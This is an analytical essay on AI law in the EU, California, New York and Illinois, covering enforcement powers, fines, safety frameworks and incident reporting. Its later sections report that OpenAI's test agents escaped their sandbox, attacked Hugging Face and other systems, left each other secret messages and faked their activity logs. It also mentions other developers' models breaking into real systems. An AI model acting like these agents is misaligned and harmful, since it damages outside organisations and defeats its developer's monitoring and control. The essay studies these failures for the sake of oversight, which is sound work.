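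Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on a panel of independent scientists to raise the alarm about dangerous models until the AI Office could enforce the rules. But the Commission appointed the panel's members only in June 2026, two months before the office's enforcement powers began, so the office had neither those powers nor the panel for most of the year-long gap.

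### The powers and the largest possible fine

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the powers over general-purpose models (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that build on one another.

Under Article 91, the AI Office can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if the scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do it, and this can include access to source code. Under Article 93, the Office can order a company to comply with the law, reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, withdraw the model from the market. A company can offer commitments to avoid such an order, and the Commission can make them binding,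 as it can under the Digital Services Act.

The Commission can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

For Alphabet, which owns Google, Christoph puts the ceiling at more than €9 billion. Alphabet's revenue in 2025 was a little over $400 billion, which gives:

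0.03 × $400 billion = $12 billion

Alphabet's maximum fine would be somewhat more than €10 billion, far more than US state laws on frontier AI allow. But the deterrent is weaker than that figure suggests, because a breach may go undetected. If the Commission detected one breach in ten and always imposed the maximum, the expected fine would be $1.2 billion, about what Alphabet takes in on an average day. Actual fines will probably be lower. The Commission fined X €120 million in 2025, which suggests that it does not begin with the largest sums available.

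The ceiling also lags behind a fast-growing company's revenue. If a developer's revenue triples in a year, 3 percent of last year's turnover is only 1 percent of this year's. Such a company may have more to fear from an order to take a model off the European market, which would cost it current sales and send its customers to competitors.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Developers of the most advanced models had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, thinks the requests show that the AI Office expects companies to have prepared (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Christoph had argued in May that early requests would make supervision routine, whereas waiting for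 a visible failure would signal that the regulator only reacts to problems.

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations during tests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on September 11 a Commission spokesman called it "high time" for the companies to get their models under control and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

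The scientific panel contributed questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the AI Office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the case had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. The move from conversation to voluntary documents to formal demands roughly follows the sequence that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. By early December the Commission had not announced a fine, a compulsory evaluation or a corrective order under these powers, so it had not yet shown that it would use the harsher sanctions on which their theory depends.

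The Commission may not have the legal authority to go much further in this case. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. Some lawyers argue that it does not, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use.

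The code is clearer than the Act on this point, because signatories commit to managing risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But the code matters legally only as a way of meeting the Act's duties. If those duties do not cover testing, the Commission cannot enforce the commitment that OpenAI and Anthropic may have broken.

### Whether it has the staff

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most people in the unit have technical backgrounds. By comparison, Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it was moving more than 100 employees into safety and security work.

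A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph summarises, found that the AI Office's planned staff and budget looked inadequate for its enforcement work. It recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the number in the present safety unit, although other units do some of the same work. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that in the summer of 2026 the Commission advertised about 40 new contract posts for two of the AI Office's units. Even if all the new staff supervised models, they and the present safety unit would together make up roughly half the number Pour Demain recommended.

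The AI Office's duties are also growing, as it now enforces rules for AI systems that run on their provider's own model and for those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists some extra help, including the 60-member scientific panel, a lead scientific adviser from Oxford and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Most of the panel's members are academics with other jobs, so they can more easily help the AI Office improve its questions than carry out its investigations.

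Access has also been slow. The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model after a three-month delay, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Developers now release new models so often that an evaluation that starts three months late may test a model that is no longer the company's best.

Outside evaluators could do some of the work that the AI Office can't. The Office is now considering evaluators who would work inside a developer for long periods with much the same access as employees. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on the idea in January 2027. The questions include who should grade such evaluators, what they may publish and how long a company may delay them.

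## State laws that make developers follow their own safety frameworks

On January 1, 2026, California became the first US state to require large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is stricter than the EU code in one respect. A company that breaks its own framework breaks California law, whereas a breach of the EU code is only evidence that the company may have failed in its duties under the AI Act. SB 53 is less strict in most other respects. The EU code prescribes risk tiers, safety margins and outside testing, while SB 53 mostly requires a company to describe what it does about them.

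### Who the law covers

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. As a rough guide, 100,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would pass the threshold in about a month:

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

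A developer above this threshold counts as a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must have a safety framework. Smaller ones must still publish a basic report on each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the section on penalties covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that ignored these duties would face no fine under it. A well-funded start-up could train a very powerful model before its annual revenue passed $500 million. The Legislature acknowledged in the bill that smaller companies' models may one day need further legislation.

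The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

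### What the law leaves to the company

A large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. The table covers six of them.

| Subject | What the framework must describe | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | How the company sets and tests thresholds | Where the thresholds lie and which tests count |
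| Safeguards | How it responds to the test results | Which safeguards it uses and how strong they are |
| Release and extensive internal use | How it reviews risks and safeguards before deciding | Whether any result would stop it |
| Outside assessment | How it uses third parties | Whom it invites, when, and what they may see |
| Standards | How it incorporates official standards and industry best practice | Which ones, and how closely it follows them |
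| Modified models | How it decides that a change is large enough to need a new report | Where that line falls |

Under the duty in the last row, a large developer must publish a report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow its framework. An ordinary system card or model card is enough. The company's own framework helps determine when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

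In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher presents the Midas Project's case that Google took advantage of this kind of latitude. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". The company first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model applied, then said it had also done additional ones. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers from the scores and the timing that users had spent those seven days with an unannounced new model. Google's account was different, and no outsider could determine which was right.

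A company may also rewrite its framework at any time without anyone's approval. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The wording seems to allow a company to change a rule, release a model under the new rule and publish the change a few weeks later, though no court has tested this.

The law requires less openness about models that only the developer's staff use. The developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments for these models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office keeps these summaries confidential. An analysis by the California Assembly lists this among several amendments that softened the bill. In public documents, developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but they must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted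 text for five years.

### Misleading statements, whistleblowers and enforcement

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are complying with their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption covers only statements, so a company that breaks its framework after misreading it in good faith still breaks the law.

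The state cannot easily see a breach from outside, so it relies heavily on employees to report one. The law protects those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, the serious events that developers must report to the state. These employees may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public. If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. The amendments removed this protection for contractors. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who raised a concern every month, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

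Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. A Californian watchdog that finds a breach can only complain, unlike the public interest groups in Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme. The advocacy group ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. These can work, but they are more likely to reveal a scandal than a quiet failure to carry out a test.

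### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation came five weeks after the law took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats it as the company's first model with "High" cybersecurity capability, which means roughly that it could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery of useful security flaws. The model reached OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. In one, it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for the previous Codex model. OpenAI was not certain the model was that capable but could not rule it out, so it applied the rating as a precaution.

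OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires, among other things, "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment" for a model with a "High" cyber rating. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 by not putting these safeguards in place.

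OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It said the framework required these safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" in the system card and said it would clarify it in future versions.

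OpenAI more or less conceded the facts. It monitored its staff's use of Codex, but asynchronously, so the monitoring did not act in time to prevent harm. OpenAI wrote in the card that this would not be adequate for the formal report on safeguards against such internal risks. If the safeguards were compulsory, OpenAI almost certainly failed to meet the requirement.

### Testing both readings

The wording favours the Midas Project. The framework presents its requirements in a table, with one column for risks and another for safeguards. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the risks column, and the safeguards column has no such condition. OpenAI included other conditions on the safeguards, such as limiting those against misuse to "external deployment", so it could have added one about autonomy.

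A second table in the framework supports this reading. Under it, OpenAI should require a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that has both long-range autonomy and a "High" rating in any area. The cyber clause would add little to this general rule if it applied only to models with long-range autonomy. At least one outside reader had also understood the clause this way before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a "High" cyber rating, though with the qualifier "probably".

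OpenAI's best argument is that the safeguard has no purpose for a model without long-range autonomy. The column heading describes the safeguards as "risk-specific", so each one should address a risk in the column beside it. The only risk there that involves a model acting against OpenAI is that a model with long-range autonomy might get around the company's technical controls. This is a reasonable account of why OpenAI wrote the clause, but it doesn't make that reason a condition for applying the clause. Companies often adopt precautions because they are unsure whether a danger is present.

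The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments that can show that safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. OpenAI could therefore have accepted that the clause applied and tried to satisfy it by demonstrating that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to cause severe harm, but its reply did not take this approach. The two readings differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof. The Midas Project's reading required OpenAI to make a convincing case that the model lacked autonomy, while OpenAI's reading allowed it to go ahead as long as it had no good evidence that the model was autonomous.

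That difference mattered because the evidence was limited. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. It also noted signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated attacks, and reported that government testers at CAISI had seen the model make progress after tens of hours of work. But when the security company Irregular gave the model complex, multi-stage cyber scenarios, it solved none of them. OpenAI had assumed the worst about cyber capability because it could not rule it out, but it did not do the same for autonomy, though its conclusion there may well have been right.

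Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote on X that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler agreed. None of the people arguing was neutral, since an Encode organisation had sponsored SB 53, and the Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules. Still, the Midas Project's simplest point is hard to answer, which is that OpenAI could have amended the clause before releasing the model if it thought the clause was unclear. SB 53 would only have required it to publish the change and a reason. Under Braithwaite's scheme, an agency might have asked what the clause meant before approving it.

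No authority has publicly ruled on the dispute, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project renewed its criticism in July, after other OpenAI models had reportedly operated on their own for days while breaking into another company. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI later introduced monitoring for misalignment across all agentic uses of its model Astra, with a security team that can interrupt risky activity. This is much closer to what the disputed clause describes, but it does not settle whether the company was required to do the same in February.

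### What a violation costs

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in late November 2026, as The Wall Street Journal reported. At that rate, the maximum penalty for one violation is about ten minutes' income:

$50 billion ÷ 525,600 minutes in a year = about $95,000 a minute

$1 million ÷ $95,000 = about 10.5 minutes

The California Legislature cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million while considering the bill. For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, even $10 million would have been less than two hours of turnover. Under the EU's 3 percent rule, the same company could face a fine of $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum.

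A more useful comparison is between the penalty and what a company gains by breaking a rule. If a safeguard delayed a new model by a week, and the model would increase revenue by 5 percent, the delay would cost the company about $48 million. Even if the attorney general were certain to find the breach and win the case, the fines would match that amount only after 48 separate violations.

The total penalty therefore depends heavily on the number of violations, and SB 53 does not explain how to count them. In the Codex case, the attorney general might have alleged one violation for the missing safeguards and another for a misleading statement about them, for a maximum of $2 million. If each day without a required safeguard counted separately, the maximum for three months would be roughly $90 million, or 16 hours of OpenAI's revenue. A court might accept that approach, but the law does not mention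 daily penalties, and the penalty for each violation must reflect its severity.

Developers have reasons besides fines to follow their frameworks. An investigation could expose internal emails and test results, take up executives' time and prompt questions from other regulators. SB 53 leaves duties under other laws intact, so someone injured by a model might also cite the developer's breach of its framework as evidence of negligence. The resulting costs could easily exceed $1 million. Reputation is a less certain deterrent, because it works best when the public can tell that a company has broken a promise. Few customers are likely to leave over a dispute about whether a phrase in one column of a table applies to the next column.

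Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 mainly as a way of producing evidence for later policy. By that standard, the Codex episode was a partial success. OpenAI disclosed its rating, its doubts about testing and the weakness of its monitoring. Outsiders used these disclosures to challenge the company, but they could not get an answer from anyone with the authority to give one.

### New York and Illinois

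New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois passed SB 315 in mid-2026. According to KPMG (2026), the Illinois law is based on New York's and California's laws and shares their aim of reducing catastrophic risks from powerful models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state bills are converging on a requirement that developers publish safety frameworks and carry them out.

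New York went further than California in overseeing developers. Under the final terms Hochul announced, companies have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The law also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and publish annual reports. A dedicated office could build the expertise to question a framework, which an attorney general with many other responsibilities may lack. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so there is no record yet of how the office will use its position.

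The penalties are still small. A first violation in New York can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million, or about half an hour of OpenAI's revenue. The legislature originally passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, along with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul negotiated lower penalties and the removal of the ban. The ban was the bill's most important departure from California's approach, because it would have applied regardless of what a company's framework contained.

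The Regulatory Studies Center at George Washington University expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard among the three states wherever they operate. That makes sense for things like reporting deadlines, since a company that can report in 72 hours has little reason to keep a slower system for California. A common standard helps less with the content of frameworks, because a developer can use one framework in several states and still decide for itself how much risk to accept.

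Federal law may also override these statutes. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and KPMG warns that the federal government may challenge some state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override them. According to Gallagher, the recommendations did not include a federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks.

### The incentive to promise less

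SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its framework but not for promising little in the first place. Suppose one developer promises five safeguards and delivers four, while another promises one and delivers it. The first may be safer, but only the first has broken the law. A cautious lawyer would advise both to promise less, or to use words such as "appropriate" that make a breach hard to prove. The same incentive affected LinkedIn, which cut its commitments under the EU disinformation code by about half shortly before auditors could check them.

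Other pressures work in the other direction. The framework must address all ten subjects, and a company that removes a commitment must publish its reasons. Customers, employees and governments may also prefer a developer that promises more. Comparing the frameworks companies wrote for the law with their earlier ones can show which pressure is stronger.

OpenAI published such a document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28, 2026, nearly four months after the Codex dispute began. It is the company's official framework under SB 53 and also the public summary of the framework that the EU code requires. The older Preparedness Framework remains in place, and OpenAI (2026) says it includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

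| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Models that can automate ordinary cyberattacks | Safeguards to a stated standard for security, misuse and, in large-scale internal use, misalignment | "Appropriate" safeguards, which OpenAI tailors to the model |
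| Models that can attack well-defended systems without human help | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Do not deploy unless safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level |
| Manipulation of public opinion | Left to other OpenAI policies | Included, but the approach is "exploratory" |
| Loss of control | Addressed partly through research categories | Three risk tiers, mostly "exploratory" |

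The new framework covers smaller disasters and more kinds of risk than the old one, and its promise not to deploy a model with unacceptable risks is legally enforceable in California. But it is less specific about what OpenAI must do. It repeats the older document's description of a model with "High" cyber capability almost word for word, but omits the list of safeguards that followed from the rating. It also has no counterpart to the clause at issue in February. A critic making the same complaint today would have to show that OpenAI's safeguards were not "appropriate", which is much harder than showing that a required safeguard was missing. The binding text also no longer includes the explicit promise to halt development.

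Anthropic had separated its voluntary policy from its legal compliance document even earlier. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the law would formalise. But before the law took effect, it wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic said the new document would meet its legal obligations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain "our voluntary safety policy". Gallagher criticises the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them.

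This choice mattered in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pause promise from the voluntary policy. If that policy had been its framework under SB 53, the company would have had to publish a justification within 30 days, which it did anyway. More importantly, the promise would have been enforceable until Anthropic dropped it.

These cases are good evidence that two leading developers kept their most demanding promises out of the documents they chose for legal compliance, but weaker evidence that the law made the companies less careful. Neither abandoned its voluntary framework when it wrote a legal one, and both had innocent reasons for a separate document. A compliance framework has to follow the headings of several laws, while a voluntary policy can change as the company learns. The pause promise also came under commercial pressure unrelated to California's law.

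The voluntary documents may still have some legal effect. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, so a developer that falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy could face a penalty. The attorney general might also argue that a voluntary policy is a "frontier AI framework", since the law's definition covers any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. A company would reply that it has to comply only with the framework it adopted to satisfy SB 53, and no court has decided the question.

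Independent audits would help establish whether companies keep their promises, but would not strengthen those promises. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its legal framework because the framework is so easy to follow. The obvious remedy is for a legislature to set minimum standards for what frameworks contain. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie guide, has said that SB 53's lack of prescribed standards is arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too quickly for policymakers to know which standards are best. His argument counts against writing particular tests into a statute, but less against simply requiring a framework to attach a definite consequence to each of its own thresholds.

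The EU code already has some influence on the Californian documents. OpenAI uses the same text for the EU and California, and the code's requirement for measurable risk tiers may partly explain why that text contains tiers. But California's attorney general cannot enforce any firmer commitments that appear only in the full version the AI Office receives.

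## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and what the rules missed

SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The first serious test of this duty came in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. State officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the intrusion.

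### From the first signs to the disclosure

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks, so that it could measure the most they could do. It ran the tests in an environment that was meant to have no open internet access. Copies of the models, working as agents, left that environment and looked for the answers to their test, which they guessed Hugging Face might have.

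Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The June alert is in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security tool flags suspicious activity, and staff on call decide that the test can continue |
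| July 5–8 | After an outage that the agents caused, OpenAI repairs the affected system and resumes its cyber tests |
| July 10–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face, which has detected the intrusion itself, announces it |
| July 19–20 | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents and then to the attack on Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and discloses its part publicly |
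| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a full report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, publish their own |

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took some private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system. They also copied private test data into a public dataset. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets. The agents also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and by July 19 they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

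Most of the agents gained nothing by this. They already had the answers they needed, but wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring would reject them.

OpenAI's first account was less complete than its later one. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. OpenAI did have an internal alert on July 19, but by then Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and announced it. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after the FBI had been notified, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). In the July post, OpenAI described its findings as preliminary and did not mention the signs from May, which it disclosed five weeks later.

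Other developers then reported similar events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests they had been told were simulations. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems, and Google made a similar disclosure in September.

### SB 53's definition, clause by clause

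The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. **Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.** The intrusion injured nobody, so this clause does not apply whatever happened to the weights.

2. **Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises.** The agents' conduct fits the law's description of such a risk closely, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the definition also requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the known harm was far smaller.

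3. **Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.** OpenAI did lose control of its agents for days, but again nobody was injured.

4. **Deception of the developer.** The model must use deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This clause does not require any actual harm.

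KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons why OpenAI had no duty to report. The first is that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. That describes three of the law's clauses but omits the one on deception. The second is that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking.

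So the answer depends on the deception clause. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found it "far from clear" whether the clause applied. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but might simply have used every available means to solve their task. They considered the exclusion for evaluations arguably irrelevant, for the reason above. They thought increased catastrophic risk was the hardest element to satisfy, because the harm was limited and most improvements in a model's abilities raise the risk somewhat.

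Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In August, according to Mission Local, METR reported that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a clear case of deceiving a monitor. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. A lawyer could quote that statement as an admission of increased risk, although OpenAI could reply that the clause must refer to something closer to a catastrophe than the theft of test answers.

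The case for a duty to report therefore looks stronger than KQED's account suggests, though the risk element could still defeat it. But Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He testified 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their findings. His opinion also isn't binding, because only the attorney general can sue over a missing report and a court would have to interpret the clause.

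Even if the clause applied, a developer would not know it had anything to report until it knew that its model was deceptive and that the deception indicated greater danger. Arnold and Llerena point out that reports are supposed to produce that kind of information. The clause also means that a company that investigates less thoroughly will find fewer incidents it has to report.

### How the gap got into the law

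The gap was partly the Legislature's choice. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required companies to report incidents including major cyberattacks and loss of control of a model, according to a press release from the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener. Either category might have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. Later amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to an analysis for the Legislature.

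There was a reasonable argument for a narrower duty, since an emergency office should not receive a report every time a model misbehaves in a test. The office's spokesperson similarly told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. But requiring physical injury is a strange way to filter software incidents. A developer would not have to report a model that breaks into a hospital's records, even though it would have to report one that causes a minor injury when it escapes the developer's control.

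The state would also have learned fairly little from a report. Under SB 53, a company must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The company does not have to say when staff first noticed a problem or whether anyone considered stopping the test. Reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymous, combined information about them each year from 2027. The public learned far more from OpenAI's blog posts than it would have from a report under the law.

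### What OpenAI's framework required

SB 53 also requires a large developer's framework to explain how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The attorney general could therefore pursue OpenAI for breaking its framework even if the company had no duty to report the intrusion.

The most relevant provision is the Preparedness Framework's clause on misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", which was also at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. OpenAI could argue that a test is not a deployment, and SB 53's definition of "deploy" excludes access given mainly for evaluation. But more than a thousand agents sharing a secret message board got around OpenAI's controls on a large scale, which was just as dangerous whether OpenAI called it a test or a deployment.

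If the clause did apply, OpenAI probably did not comply with it. The company's systems for monitoring its models' written reasoning covered many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT.

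OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters, because otherwise it would have measured the filters as well as the models. But that reason does not apply to monitoring, which can be done without limiting what a model does.

The agents had also found previously unknown flaws and used them against a real company, so the internal model may have reached the level at which the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development. In late July OpenAI said it would take the matter to its safety committees under the framework after finishing its review. In August it treated a later model, Astra, as possibly having reached that level, and paused some internal work on it until better security was in place.

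The Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's official framework under SB 53, is vaguer and offers less to enforce, but the Midas Project made a more specific allegation in September. It alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, and had failed to do so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). It is much easier to prove that a promised document is missing than that a safeguard is inadequate.

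After the intrusion, OpenAI adopted some firmer rules. It now requires monitoring in every test or training run that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July. When staff receive one of the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule might have changed the decision of June 27. It is also specific enough that a breach could be clearly identified, although outsiders will learn of one only if OpenAI or an employee tells them.

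### The staff warnings

In September, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives months before the intrusion to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. According to the article, which The Straits Times reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

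According to 杨's (2026) Chinese summary of the article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He added that the company had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve its safety work faster.

This reply does not address why executives let the tests continue. The Times had seen the emails, though it relied on unnamed employees for what happened afterwards. OpenAI also later identified the gap they described, a lack of monitoring during tests, as a contributing factor. In OpenAI's own account, the leaders who responded to the July outage did not know what another team had seen in May. The Times describes executives who had been told about a weakness and put the schedule first. Both could be true of a large company, but a better alert system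 would help only with the failure to share information.

The two employees did roughly what SB 53 is meant to encourage. But its whistleblower protections don't require managers to act on a warning, and they don't cover employees who take the same concern to an outside evaluator. The lack of protection for going to evaluators may matter, because OpenAI later dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. One had been the company's contact with METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information" in breach of its policies. That may be accurate, but the dismissals also give other employees a reason to tell evaluators as little as possible.

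### Subpoenas and inquiries

The evaluators could not have determined what OpenAI's leaders knew. Mission Local reports that the company limited them to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, which excludes the signs from May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. METR and Redwood Research were open about these terms. Their report is still the main independent evidence about the agents' behaviour, but it is much less useful as evidence about the company.

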